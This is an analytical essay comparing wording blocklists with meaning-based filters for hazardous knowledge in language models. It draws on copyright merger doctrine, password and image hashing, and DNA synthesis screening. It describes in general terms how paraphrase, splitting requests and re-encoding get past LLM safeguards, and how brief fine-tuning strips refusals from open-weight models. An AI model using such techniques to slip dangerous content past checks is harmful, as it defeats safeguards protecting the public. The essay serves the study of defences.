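# Why filtering specific wordings fails when the hazard lies in the underlying idea

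## Ideas, wordings and hazardous knowledge

Companies that run language models try to keep them from passing on knowledge that could help someone do serious harm. The simplest tool for this is a blocklist, a list of words or sentences that the service will not print. Suppose a service wants to keep a tea recipe secret and blocks the sentence "Steep two spoonfuls of leaves in hot water for three minutes." A user asks for the recipe, and the model tells them to put two spoons of tea in a pot, add water that has just boiled, and strain after 180 seconds. This reply gives the user the recipe without using the blocked sentence.

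The banned sentence and the reply express the same idea. An *idea* is the content of a statement, which stays the same when the words change. An *expression* is a particular wording, code or sequence that conveys the idea. Most ideas can be expressed in many ways. US copyright law deals with the few that can't under a doctrine called merger. This doctrine is relevant to filters because blocking the only workable wordings of an idea comes close to blocking the idea.

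A *wording filter* checks a text for listed strings, patterns or close matches to them, for example to enforce a rule against printing any slur from a fixed list. A *meaning filter* is meant to classify a text by what it conveys, for example to enforce a rule against explaining how to commit a crime. Developers usually build a meaning filter by training a model for the purpose. Computer scientists call wording filters syntactic and meaning filters semantic.

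Both kinds have the same general form. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, write a filter as a function f applied to a text x, with P as the set of all permitted texts:

f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise.

The filter passes a permitted text through unchanged and replaces any other text with x′, a permitted text that is typically a sentence of refusal. The two kinds of filter differ in P, the set of permitted texts. For the tea blocklist, P is every text that lacks the banned sentence, and a program can check that exactly and almost instantly. For a meaning filter, P is every text that does not convey the recipe, and no simple search settles whether a text belongs there. The blocklist enforced its P perfectly, but the operator had picked the wrong P. A very strict wording filter permits only answers someone has approved in advance. No paraphrase gets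 past it, but Glukhov and colleagues observe that a model behind such a filter becomes little more than a large lookup table.

### Data hazards and idea hazards

How much a wording filter can do depends on what makes the information dangerous. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It then classifies these hazards by the form in which the information spreads. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without a detailed specification, such as the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. That idea may be enough to guide a suitably prepared developer, because "the details can be figured out". Sometimes showing that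 something is possible is enough to make others more likely to try it and succeed.

Secret tea recipes can also differ in this way. The secret of one house blend might be a table of eleven leaves with their weights to a tenth of a gram, while the secret of another is that the maker smokes the leaves over pine wood. A rival who learns about the pine smoke can work out the rest of that recipe in a few afternoons, but learning only that the first blend has eleven leaves would barely help.

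The two secrets call for different controls. The weights are useful only if they arrive intact, so every useful copy looks much like the original and a program can search for it, though it may miss a copy that converts grams to ounces or spells out the digits. The owner can also withhold the table and talk freely about everything else. The pine smoke fits in half a sentence, which can be worded in countless ways. Withholding details gains the owner little, since the rival never needed them. To control an idea like that, the owner has to recognise it in any wording, or consider who is asking and whether that person has the skill to use the answer. Much dangerous technical knowledge probably combines the two, with steps that anyone could restate and figures that must be exact.

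Two more of Bostrom's categories bear on filters. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws notice to a potent idea, even a published one, because an adversary would otherwise have to search a vast number of ideas for the most effective way to do harm. Suppression can create this hazard, since an adversary who learns that an idea is being hidden may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, which he describes as a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the Thatcher government tried to ban it. This suggests that a detailed blocklist of dangerous ideas would itself be dangerous if it leaked. An *evocation hazard* comes from the manner of presentation, as when a vivid account of an event sets off mental states that a dry account would not. Wording filters suit this hazard, as they suit slurs, because the harm lies in the wording. They work poorly on hazardous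 knowledge, because a dry paraphrase conveys it as well as the original.

Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because ignorance has dangers of its own and policies that restrict information have often served special interests.

### Where a service can intervene

A developer who does want control can exercise it in five places: the training data, the model's own refusals, the incoming request, the outgoing answer and the user's account. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice among the forum's member AI companies, covers all five and their known weaknesses.

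Developers can remove documents from the training data before a model learns from them, either by wording, with keyword filters that remove every document containing certain terms, or by subject, with trained classifiers. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on data stripped of text on dual-use biology kept their general capabilities, scored low on stand-in tests of biothreat knowledge, and withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training designed to restore that knowledge. The main obstacle to this approach is that dual-use knowledge has legitimate uses as well as harmful ones. Facts about pathogens serve vaccine research as well as weapons, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all such material would badly damage a model's value to science and medicine. A model may also infer a missing idea from harmless documents or get it from the user during a conversation. *Second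 Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, adds that developers can hardly be sure they have found every harmful passage in datasets of this size. It also reports early evidence that removal works better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

Developers next use *refusal training*, in which they show the model examples of harmful requests being refused and reward it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. This doesn't remove the model's knowledge. According to the forum, it changes surface behaviour but not the underlying capabilities, and a model that refuses a blunt request may still comply when a user rephrases it, splits it into steps or puts it in a different context.

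The next two places are outside the model itself. An *input check* examines the request before the model answers, and an *output check* examines the answer before the user sees it. Either can be a plain pattern match, a trained classifier or a *probe*, which is a small classifier that works on the model's internal activity instead of the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models now routinely run separate checks on requests and answers, because training alone has not proved robust enough to prevent all misuse. An output check has an advantage over an input check, because a useful answer must convey the tea recipe somehow, however innocently the user words the request. The replacement for a blocked answer can also vary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a service that sends blocked requests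 to a second, less capable model, so x′ is a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

Operators can also apply safeguards at the level of the account. They can look across many requests, keep logs, send flagged cases to human reviewers, or ask users to prove who they are before giving them fuller access. Logs sometimes reveal patterns that checking one message at a time will miss, though users may not want their conversations kept. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, describes how the company combined trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and detection after the conversation for GPT-6 Astra. For accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of requests about cyberattacks. Two people can therefore send the same words and get different answers, which isn't possible with a filter that looks only at text.

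Bengio and colleagues call this layering *defence-in-depth*, meaning that if one safeguard fails, another may still hold. How much it helps depends on whether the layers fail together. Suppose three checks each miss one reworded request in ten. If their misses are unrelated, only one rewording in a thousand gets past all three. If all three react to the same surface features of the text, they will miss the same rewordings, and one in ten will still get through. Some layers may also be missing. Users can run and alter an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters are public, without the developer's filters. The developer's only lasting influence on such a model is through its training data and refusal training, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on as few as several dozen harmful examples can undo a model's refusals.

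### Robustness at a tolerable cost

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards should block. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives a similar definition in its glossary of attacks on machine learning: an attack by the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Rewording a request is one of the simplest ways to attempt one. Many jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, while a *universal jailbreak* is a single strategy that works on most of the target questions in a domain. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that making any model fully jailbreak-proof is "probably impossible".

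Filters also flag some harmless cases, which are called *false positives*. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the filter flags. (A harmful case that it misses is a false negative.) Even a low rate can block many harmless requests when most requests are harmless. If a service receives a million requests, of which a hundred are harmful, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% blocks about ten thousand harmless requests. That is about a hundred for each harmful one, even if the filter catches every harmful request.

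*Paraphrase-robust refusal* means refusing a harmful request in every wording that keeps its meaning, while still answering harmless requests. The second condition is easy to overlook, but without it a system could meet the definition by refusing everything. P would then contain only the refusal, so the system would block every rewording of the tea recipe along with every other answer.

Guard models, which are separate models that label requests or answers as safe or unsafe, can give consistent labels across different wordings without being accurate. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) call a guard G perfectly robust on an answer a₀ if label(G(aᵢ)) = label(G(a₀)) for every paraphrase aᵢ that keeps the meaning of a₀. A guard that passes everything meets this condition, and so does one that blocks everything, because the labels only have to agree. When Pinneri and Louizos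 trained guards to match the average score across a set of paraphrases, the guards drifted towards rating everything safe. Their labels flipped less often, but their accuracy on a standard benchmark fell, a result the researchers describe as robust "in a trivial sense".

Commercial services have deliberately accepted some overblocking. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. In August it retrained the classifier with more precise exceptions for harmless uses, and the number of diverted biology requests fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic became stricter on cybersecurity after researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. It trained a new classifier that blocks that method in over 99% of cases, and accepted that this would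 interrupt ordinary coding and debugging more often.

A developer cannot make a model safe simply by having it refuse more requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between how often they refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Within a single classifier, lowering the threshold for blocking does catch more harm, though it also stops more innocent requests. But models differ so much in how well they tell harmful prompts from harmless ones that refusal rates alone are almost no use for comparing their safety.

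Any claim of robustness therefore needs at least two numbers, one for how well the model handles unsafe requests and one for how well it avoids needless refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) follows this practice, at least in outline, and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both. The usual tests of over-refusal also score each prompt separately, as *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out, so they show how often a model refuses harmless prompts but not whether a small change of wording would flip its decision. To test that, one has to put the same request in many wordings and compare the results.

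People who work on hazardous knowledge disagree about where to focus. Some would filter specific wordings, at least when an idea has so few workable wordings that a list can cover them. Others would use trained models to filter text by its meaning, however it is phrased. Sceptics, including Glukhov and colleagues, argue that neither kind of filter can give a guarantee, because a user can disguise a forbidden answer or assemble it from permitted pieces. A fourth group would keep dangerous material out of the model or restrict who can access it.

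## The copyright rule for ideas with few expressions

US copyright law gives authors control over their wording but lets anyone use their ideas. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes from protection any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", whatever form the author puts it in. Digital Law Online's *Ideas Versus Expression* reprints the drafters' explanation that other people may use the ideas and information a work reveals. If a tea merchant publishes a book of recipes, a rival can't reprint its pages but can brew every tea in it and write a competing book in different words.

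Copyright also bars only copying. Digital Law Online quotes an example that the Supreme Court used in *Mazer v. Stein* (1954). Two perfectionists independently map the same territory and produce identical maps. Each may hold a copyright in his own map, and neither infringes the other's.

The merger doctrine covers ideas that can be expressed in very few ways. A copyright in one wording leaves the idea free only if other people can express it differently. If no other workable wording exists, whoever owns the wording also owns the idea, which section 102(b) forbids. Courts then refuse to protect the expression because it has merged with the idea. The same reasoning applies to an idea with a handful of expressions. The lawyer Joseph Gratz (2020), in *Merger as a Matter of Extrinsic Constraints*, describes an idea with three expressions, each claimed by a different person. None of the three controls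 the idea alone, but together their claims prevent anyone else from expressing it.

Most ideas have many possible expressions. Lewis Clayton, of the law firm Paul Weiss, gave an example from each end of the range in *The Merger Doctrine* (2005). Writers can express the idea of a murder mystery in thousands of ways, while e = mc² has only one practical expression.

### Ledgers, contest rules and jewelled bees

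In 1859 Charles Selden copyrighted a book about a new way of keeping accounts. His system gave the same results as double-entry book-keeping but fitted the whole business of a day, a week or a month onto one page or two facing pages. He attached blank forms with ruled lines and headings to show how it worked. A competitor named Baker sold account books on much the same plan, with different headings and a different arrangement of columns. Selden's side sued, arguing that nobody could use the system without substantially the same lines and headings, so the copyright on the forms covered the system as well.

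Justice Bradley, in *Baker v. Selden* (1879), accepted that users of the system needed the forms, but concluded that this left them free to use the forms. If people can't practise a useful art without certain diagrams, he reasoned, the diagrams are "necessary incidents to the art", and an author who publishes the book gives both the art and the diagrams to the public. Selden's copyright covered his explanation, but to own the system he would have needed a patent, and the Patent Office would first have examined whether the system was new.

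In *Reconceptualizing Copyright's Merger Doctrine* (2016), the Berkeley law professor Pamela Samuelson says she thinks some courts are wrong to trace the merger doctrine to this opinion. She reads it as a case about the difference between a method and an explanation of that method. She also found that only 13 of 24 later decisions that anticipated merger cited the opinion.

A dispute over a sweepstakes traces back to 1959, when a man named Morrissey sent several companies, including Procter & Gamble, a set of contest rules in which entrants used their social security numbers. According to *Copyright–Protection Denied to Verbal Expression of Simple Subject Matter*, a comment in the *Michigan Law Review*, Procter & Gamble never replied, and three years later it launched a "Shopping Fling Sweepstakes" that also used social security numbers. Its first rule, printed on boxes of Tide detergent,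 was nearly identical to Morrissey's. The rules covered such things as where entrants should write their names and addresses.

Procter & Gamble's own evidence showed that the rule could be worded in more than one way. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, still ruled for the company, because the matter was so simple that it allowed only a limited number of wordings, and a few people could use up all of them "by copyrighting a mere handful of forms". The judges wrote that copyright was not "a game of chess in which the public can be checkmated". On this reasoning, Morrissey would have lost even if the company had copied his rule on purpose.

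The jeweller Herbert Rosenthal had a copyright on a gold pin shaped like a bee, with nineteen small white jewels on its back. Edward and Lucy Kalpakian sold a line of twenty or more jewelled bees in three sizes, with nine to thirty jewels of various kinds and colours, and Rosenthal's company claimed that the whole line infringed. The trial judge repeatedly asked the company's lawyer how a competitor might place jewels on a bee's back without infringing. The lawyer eventually conceded that, "not being a jeweler", he couldn't think of a way. In *Herbert Rosenthal Jewelry Corp. v. Kalpakian*, Judge Browning (1971) concluded that Rosenthal was in effect claiming the entire business of making jewelled bees. The pins were no more alike than any two jewel-covered bees had to be. Because idea and expression were "indistinguishable", the Kalpakians could go on selling their pins.

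Seven months earlier Rosenthal had won a case over the same bee. In the Second Circuit's *Herbert Rosenthal Jewelry Corp. v. Grossbardt* (1970), two jewellers bought one of the pins, made a rubber mould from it and sold the duplicates at lower prices. They disputed the pin's originality and its copyright notice, and lost. Samuelson describes copyright in depictions of natural things as "thin", meaning that usually only an exact or nearly exact copy infringes it. This reconciles the two results, in which a bee moulded from Rosenthal's pin infringed and a bee that another jeweller had designed did not.

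In 1968 the jewellers with the mould also made an exact copy of Rosenthal's jewelled turtle pin, and a court ordered them to stop selling it. A few years later their company released another gold turtle, half as thick as Rosenthal's, with a curved tail and no jewels in its eyes. They said they had designed this one independently, and Rosenthal had no evidence of direct copying. In *Herbert Rosenthal Jewelry Corporation v. Honora Jewelry Co, Inc* (1974), the Second Circuit found that the new turtle did not infringe. Rosenthal had pointed to his oval cluster of ten jewels, but the judges thought it just followed the shape of a turtle's back.

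None of these opinions used "merger" as the name of a doctrine. That usage came from *Apple v. Franklin*, which a trial court decided in 1982 and the Third Circuit decided in 1983. Franklin made a computer to compete with the Apple II and copied Apple's operating system programs exactly, so that software written for the Apple II would run on it. Samuelson traces the term to the brief by Franklin's lawyers. The Third Circuit agreed that expression merges with an idea when there are "no or few other ways" to express it, but it rejected Franklin's defence because the company had conceded that it could have rewritten at least some of the programs.

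### How judges decide what counts as few

Samuelson read 150 opinions that applied the merger doctrine or discussed it seriously, 43 of them about software. Merger defences succeeded at least in part in over half of the opinions. Her sample is strong evidence against some judges' claim that merger is rare, although it excludes opinions that only mention the doctrine in passing. The cases covered many subjects, including candle labels, maps, building codes and a taxidermist's fish.

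She found that a minority of opinions reject merger as soon as the plaintiff shows a second way to express the idea. Most allow it even when several ways exist, and many discount an alternative that is inefficient, impractical, unreasonable, illogical or contrary to what an industry expects. In *ATC v. Whatever It Takes* (2005), for instance, a seller of transmission parts copied a competitor's part names and numbers so that customers could see which parts were interchangeable. The seller could have numbered its parts in many other ways, but the Sixth Circuit thought it would be "extremely inefficient" to require a different system and allowed the copying.

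An older opinion, *Crume v. Pacific Mutual* (1944), concerned two brochures on how to reorganise insolvent insurance companies. The Seventh Circuit wrote that it would be close to preposterous to leave a method open to the public but only in "different words or phrases which mean the same thing". The judges saw that banning the natural wording can burden an idea even when people can still paraphrase it.

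Courts generally decline to say how many alternatives are too many for merger. One judge thought that nine possible forms were few enough that no author should own any of them, but this hasn't become a rule. A fixed number would be hard to apply because the count depends on how broadly one describes the idea. George Kregos, for example, sold newspapers a form listing nine kinds of statistics about baseball pitchers. The trial judge took the idea to be Kregos's approach to predicting games and found that the nine categories had merged with it. On appeal, the majority took it to be the broader idea of giving readers statistics from which to make their own predictions, and saw many ways to do that. Samuelson thinks the appeals court chose too abstract a description. Browning had admitted the problem in the bee case, writing that in close cases the choice between "idea" and "expression" may "simply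 state the result reached rather than the reason for it".

Samuelson reports that William Patry, who wrote a leading treatise on copyright, calls merger "the doctrine that is not" and spends fourteen pages debunking it. Patry argues that a defendant who pleads merger is only denying that he copied anything protectable, and that if an idea has just one expression, that expression isn't original enough to be copyrighted. This explanation works well for a formula but less well for the contest rule in Morrissey, because the trial judge found the rule unoriginal and the First Circuit rejected that reasoning before denying protection on other grounds. Whichever account is right, the outcome depends on how many ways the idea can be worded.

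The Federal Circuit took a stricter view of merger in *Oracle v. Google* (2014). Google had copied method headers from Java, the lines that introduce the language's ready-made functions. The trial judge ruled for Google partly because of merger, but the Federal Circuit reversed. As Samuelson describes the decision, the appeals court held that merger did not apply because the lines could have been written in other ways. It also considered only the choices open to Java's designers when they wrote the code, and gave no weight to whether Google's choices might have been narrower later. Samuelson considers both points mistaken. The Supreme Court decided the case for Google in 2021 on the ground of fair use, without settling whether copyright covered the lines.

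### Constraints from outside the author

Gratz would ask what forces a later user to repeat an author's expression, rather than how many expressions the idea has. In his account, merger occurs when some external factor effectively requires people to copy an author's words to use the idea or fact behind them. A preference for the author's style doesn't count. The constraint can be the way the world is, as with a fact, or a spreadsheet program that responds only to particular commands in a particular order.

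Gratz's clearest example is law. New York's building code requires a stair handrail to stand between 34 and 38 inches high. A private body wrote that sentence, and before the state adopted it, anyone could have put the rule differently. Now a paraphrase only describes the law, and a builder who needs the law itself needs the exact text. Gratz had a professional interest in this argument, since he was then defending a company that had posted the code online. But the Fifth Circuit had accepted a similar argument in 2002, in the case of Peter Veeck, who had posted the building code of two small Texas towns on his website.

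On Gratz's view, unlike the Federal Circuit's, merger can therefore happen long after an author finishes writing. A logo or a piece of code may start out as one choice among thousands, but if a manufacturer then builds a machine that won't start without it, it becomes an unlock code that everyone who wants to use the machine has to supply. Something similar happened in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004). Lexmark put a small program on its printer cartridges so that its printers would recognise them, and Static Control copied the program exactly onto chips for rival cartridges. Lexmark's expert described alternatives, but the Sixth Circuit dismissed them as "inefficient and repetitive".

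The most tightly constrained expression in Samuelson's sample is a table of depths and spacings for cutting keys on a particular machine, which one company copied from another in *Continental Micro v. HPC* (1997). The judge wrote, "If the numbers are changed, the idea they express changes." The contest rule is among the least constrained. No machine or statute dictated its wording, and the First Circuit relied only on how little there was to say.

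### Applying the rule to hazards

Copyright judges developed the merger doctrine to settle disputes between authors and competitors, so applying it to dangerous knowledge is an analogy. The question of how many workable wordings an idea has still applies. Putting a sentence on a blocklist is roughly like enforcing a copyright on it, because other people can no longer use those words where the blocklist applies. If the list covers every workable wording, it also blocks the idea, but if many others remain, people can still convey it.

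A judge who finds that an idea has few expressions refuses to protect any of them, because protection would take the idea away from the public. An operator wants to keep a hazardous idea from the public, so the same finding is a reason to use a blocklist. When an idea has many expressions, a judge can enforce the copyright because rivals are still free to paraphrase, but those paraphrases could also get past an operator's blocklist.

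| Workable expressions | Effect of blocking the listed wordings | Response of a copyright judge | Consequence for hazard control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few, as with a table of key depths | The idea is blocked too | Refuses protection, to keep the idea free | A wording filter may be enough |
| Many, as with a murder-mystery plot | The idea stays free in other words | Protects the wording, since others can paraphrase | A wording filter misses the hazard |

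The rows of the table match Bostrom's distinction between data hazards and idea hazards fairly well. The weights in the eleven-leaf tea blend resemble the key depths, because changing a number makes a different tea. The secret of smoking leaves over pine wood belongs in the lower row, and copyright does not help its owner. Patent law, which can cover equivalents of an invention, and secrecy law, which limits who may pass information on, come closer to what that owner wants.

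Rosenthal's pins illustrate a case between the rows. A wording filter that also catches close matches works like his thin copyright, which would stop the bee made from the rubber mould but allow the Kalpakians' bees, even though either would have satisfied a customer who wanted a jewelled bee.

Gratz's account makes the test easier to use, because an operator can rarely count the possible wordings but can often see what would go wrong if someone changed them. Searching for an exact form has some chance of working when changing a digit would make a lock, a machine or a recipe fail, but a blocklist will do little if a change only makes the sentence read worse.

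### Where the analogy breaks down

The analogy is weakest where judges discount poor alternatives. They have a good reason to do so, since a company selling transmission parts needs numbers that its customers recognise, and the law shouldn't force it to use a worse system. But somebody trying to get a dangerous answer past a filter can use a slow, clumsy or roundabout wording, as long as the reader can recover the content. Two people who wanted to pass the parts catalogue along unnoticed could likewise use any numbering they both understood. A filter may therefore have to catch a great many expressions of an idea that a court would treat as having few, and an operator who counted as judges do would trust the blocklist too much. The strict reading in *Oracle v. Google* is the better guide on this point, because an operator needs to know whether any alternative exists, even a bad one.

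A related difficulty is that the outside constraint often applies only when someone uses the information. The key-cutting machine needs exact depths, but a person can describe them to a locksmith in ordinary prose, and the locksmith can enter the numbers. Re-encoded keys and programs raise the same problem. Bradley made a similar point in 1879 when he wrote that the diagrams in a book on perspective drawing "merely stand in the place of words". Selden could likewise have described his columns and headings in a paragraph. A filter looking for the printed form would have let that paragraph through, and a careful reader could have ruled the same ledger from it.

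Copyright defendants also seldom disguise their copying to get past an automatic check. The jewellers in *Grossbardt* cast their bees from a mould, Static Control duplicated Lexmark's code, and Procter & Gamble printed its rule on detergent boxes. They sold openly and argued in court that they were entitled to what they had taken. Some needed an exact copy, since a printer won't work with an approximation. By contrast, people trying to get past a filter choose their words to pass it, and can try again within seconds if it stops them. The turtle dispute comes closest to this. A court banned the exact copy, and within a few years the same sellers were selling a different turtle. Even if they designed it independently, as they said, the ban on the first turtle gave Rosenthal no protection against the second.

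Judges also work after the fact, with both works in front of them and evidence about what else the defendant might have done, yet they can still find it hard to count the alternatives. In *Hart v. Dan Chase*, a dispute over the mannequins on which taxidermists mount fish, the trial judge found merger at the outset, and the appeals court sent the case back because he had decided "too early". After hearing the evidence he reached the same conclusion, even about the swish of the tail. The author of a blocklist has to guess beforehand how many wordings an idea allows, and can easily guess too low. Rosenthal's lawyer couldn't imagine another arrangement of jewels on a bee, but a jeweller might have. A list contains only the wordings its authors thought of, and their failure to think of more is poor evidence that there are no more.

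Copyright law and wording filters also treat innocent repetition differently. A mapmaker who independently produces the same map as someone else does not infringe, because copyright bars only copying. A wording filter blocks a listed string whoever wrote it and for whatever reason. This matters most when an idea has few expressions, since everyone with a legitimate reason to discuss it will use the same words. An operator who blocked e = mc² would block nearly every direct statement of the equation, along with most physics lessons on the subject. Courts avoid this harm by leaving merged expressions unprotected, whereas a filter produces false positives. Those may be acceptable when the expression has no everyday use, as with one firm's secret table of weights, but with dual-use knowledge, many harmless users have a reason to ask for the listed words.

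## The case for filtering wording when expressions are few

The case for filtering wording is strongest when the harm comes from one specific item rather than from an idea that anyone could restate. Many hazards are like this, and a leaked password is close to an ideal example. It works only if every character is right, so a program can look for it without understanding language, and hardly anyone has an innocent reason to type it anywhere else.

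### Lists of exact items

Under NIST's guidance on digital identity, online services should compare each new password with a list of common or compromised ones. Many services use Pwned Passwords, a public collection that the security researcher Troy Hunt assembled from data breaches. It stores each password as a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a string or a file. The same input always gives the same hash, and with a well-made hash function the only practical way to recover the input is to guess it and hash the guess. To check a password, a service hashes it, sends the first five characters of the hash to Hunt's site, and receives the rest of every listed hash that begins with those five. It then looks for a full match on its own computers, so the site never receives the password.

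Hashing also makes a blocklist less dangerous if it leaks. A thief who steals the hashes can recover weak passwords by guessing, but not a long random key.

Online services use the same technique against known images of child sexual abuse. The picture itself is harmful, because the person in it is injured again each time it circulates. Organisations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children keep hashes of images that people have reviewed, and services compare uploads with those hashes without having to hold the images. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so many services use *perceptual hashes*, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. The best known is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. It reports a match when two hashes differ by less than a set amount. Widening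 that margin catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures, and it doesn't help identify images that nobody has listed yet.

Lists like these need little computation. Looking up a hash takes about as long in a list of a hundred million entries as in a list of a thousand, and it needs no trained model. The lists are also easy to audit. When one blocks something, the operator can identify the entry responsible and delete it if it is wrong, and an outside inspector can test every entry. The same text gets the same result until someone edits the list, whereas retraining a classifier can change its results on texts that nobody was thinking about.

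False positives are very rare if the listed item is long and random. A 128-bit key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, so an unrelated document will almost never contain it by chance. A four-digit PIN also has just one written form, but there are only 10,000 possible PINs, so a filter that blocked one would also block prices, years and house numbers with the same digits.

### Counting the wordings

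Ordinary sentences are harder to list than keys, though a modest amount of rewording is no great obstacle to a computer. Take a sentence with ten replaceable words and three choices for each, the original and two synonyms. The number of possible wordings is

3 × 3 × … × 3 = 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

When something can be expressed in only a limited number of ways, a program can generate the whole list and search it in a fraction of a second, even if the list would be tedious to type by hand. A random key has exactly one form in a given code, so its list has one entry.

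Knowing all the choices is difficult. Suppose each word had four workable choices, counting the original, and the list's writer thought of only three. The list would then contain 5.6% of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible wordings. Someone picking among the four at random would get past it about 94% of the time, and someone trying to get past it would need only one unlisted word.

Operators can reduce the number of wordings they must list by *normalising* the text, which means converting it to a standard form before comparing it with the list. A sentence of fifty letters can be capitalised in 2⁵⁰ ways, about a million billion, and converting everything to small letters leaves one. Correcting common misspellings removes another large set of variants. A program can also replace synonyms with a single word, such as changing "brew" and "infuse" to "steep". Having a rule for all ten words in the example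 reduces the 59,049 wordings to one, and having rules for only seven leaves 3³ = 27, which is still a short list.

However, a program that merges words because they sometimes mean the same thing will also flag sentences in which they don't. "Steep" can describe a hill, and "leaves" can describe a guest going home. The reply that got past the tea blocklist also differed from the banned sentence in more than vocabulary. It spread the instructions over several steps, gave the steeping time as 180 seconds, and ended the steeping by straining the tea. To match the two, a program must treat 180 seconds as three minutes, which is easy, and straining the tea as the end of steeping, which requires information about tea. A normaliser that could give every text with the same meaning the same standard form would already be a meaning filter.

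### Two secrets that people rewrote

In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, released DeCSS, a short program that unscrambled the films on DVDs. US law forbids distributing tools that bypass copy protection, and eight film studios sued Eric Corley, whose hacker magazine *2600* had posted the program on its website. In 2000 Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley to keep the program off his site and to stop linking to copies elsewhere. A federal appeals court upheld the order the next year.

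By then the program existed in forms the film studios had not expected. David Touretzky, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who had testified in Corley's defence, collected versions of it on a web page, including a plain English explanation of the method. The programmer Seth Schoen wrote the program out as a poem of 465 haiku stanzas. A computer couldn't run the poem, but a programmer could have recreated the program from it. Phil Carmody found a prime number that, written in binary, was a compressed copy of the program's source code.

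The other secret was much shorter. AACS, the copy protection on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, relied on 128-bit keys, which take 32 characters to write in hexadecimal (base 16). Early in 2007 someone posted one of these keys on an internet forum, and that spring the body that licenses AACS sent legal demands to websites that repeated it. The news site Digg deleted posts containing the key, but its users put up new ones faster than the staff could remove them, and on 1 May Digg gave up. Within days a Google search for the key found several hundred thousand pages. People sang the digits, and one person drew a flag with five coloured stripes to represent the key. Computers commonly store a colour as three numbers, so the stripes held fifteen of the key's sixteen numbers, and the designer printed the last one in a corner.

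Neither episode is a clean test of a filter. Most of the copies were ordinary and sat on sites that no judge or lawyer had reached, and the people who wrote poems and drew flags were protesting in public. A program monitoring a single gateway could have caught every plain copy of the AACS key, even with a few spaces added. But the flag and the poem are a good reason to be careful about saying a secret has only one expression. The key had one form in hexadecimal and a different form in every other notation, and people can invent as many notations as they like. Glukhov and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Even a random key has few expressions only if the notation is fixed and the reader can't decode any other.

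Some systems accept a hazardous input in only one form. A login page accepts a password only as typed characters, so a service that blocks a leaked password there blocks the only form that works. The same blocklist would be much less useful on a chat service, where a person could read the password from a series of colours and turn it back into characters. When a machine needs an exact form, the best place for a wording filter is therefore just before the input reaches that machine.

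Owners can also make some secrets useless after they leak, which nobody can do with the sequence of a natural toxin. Anyone can change a leaked password, and the AACS licensors withdrew their key so that it wouldn't decrypt newer discs, although someone soon published its replacement.

### Redesigned proteins

If a wording filter can control hazardous biology anywhere, it should be able to do so at companies that make DNA to order. A customer who wants a gene has to send its actual sequence rather than a description of it, because the company's machines assemble exactly the sequence they receive and a living cell can only use instructions written in the genetic code.

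The usual check compares each order with a database of known toxins and pathogens and sends close matches to a person for review. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) describes such checks as limited tests that can rule out known hazards and their close variants. Unlike a plain blocklist, they can still match a hazard after some changes, much as perceptual hashes can for pictures.

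DNA screeners have already had to normalise their inputs, roughly as a text filter does when it ignores capital letters. A gene encodes a protein, which is a chain of amino acids, and many different DNA sequences encode the same chain. Biologists often rewrite a gene so that another organism will produce more of its protein. Tessa Alexanian, of the biosecurity nonprofit IBBIS, recalls in a Microsoft Research podcast that once this practice became universal, every screener had to compare the encoded proteins as well as the DNA. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, comparing proteins can reveal a resemblance that remains after someone has modified the DNA.

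But proteins also have something like synonyms, since two different chains of amino acids can fold into similar shapes and do the same job in a cell. Working proteins are rare. Abel and colleagues write that fewer than one in 10¹¹ possible chains may be able to perform even a simple binding task. Yet a chain of only 75 amino acids, with 20 options at each position, has 20⁷⁵ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁹⁷. Even if the share that worked were a billion times smaller than one in 10¹¹, more than 10⁷⁷ sequences would still work, which a court would probably not consider few and nobody could list.

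In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began to investigate whether AI design software could exploit this gap. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) compares redesigning a protein to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. In it, Horvitz says, "This is about what the sequence does, not just how it looks." In the first trial, the screening software at two large DNA companies failed to flag thousands of redesigned versions of the toxin ricin. The researchers told government biosecurity officials and the makers of screening software, and waited to publish until patches were available.

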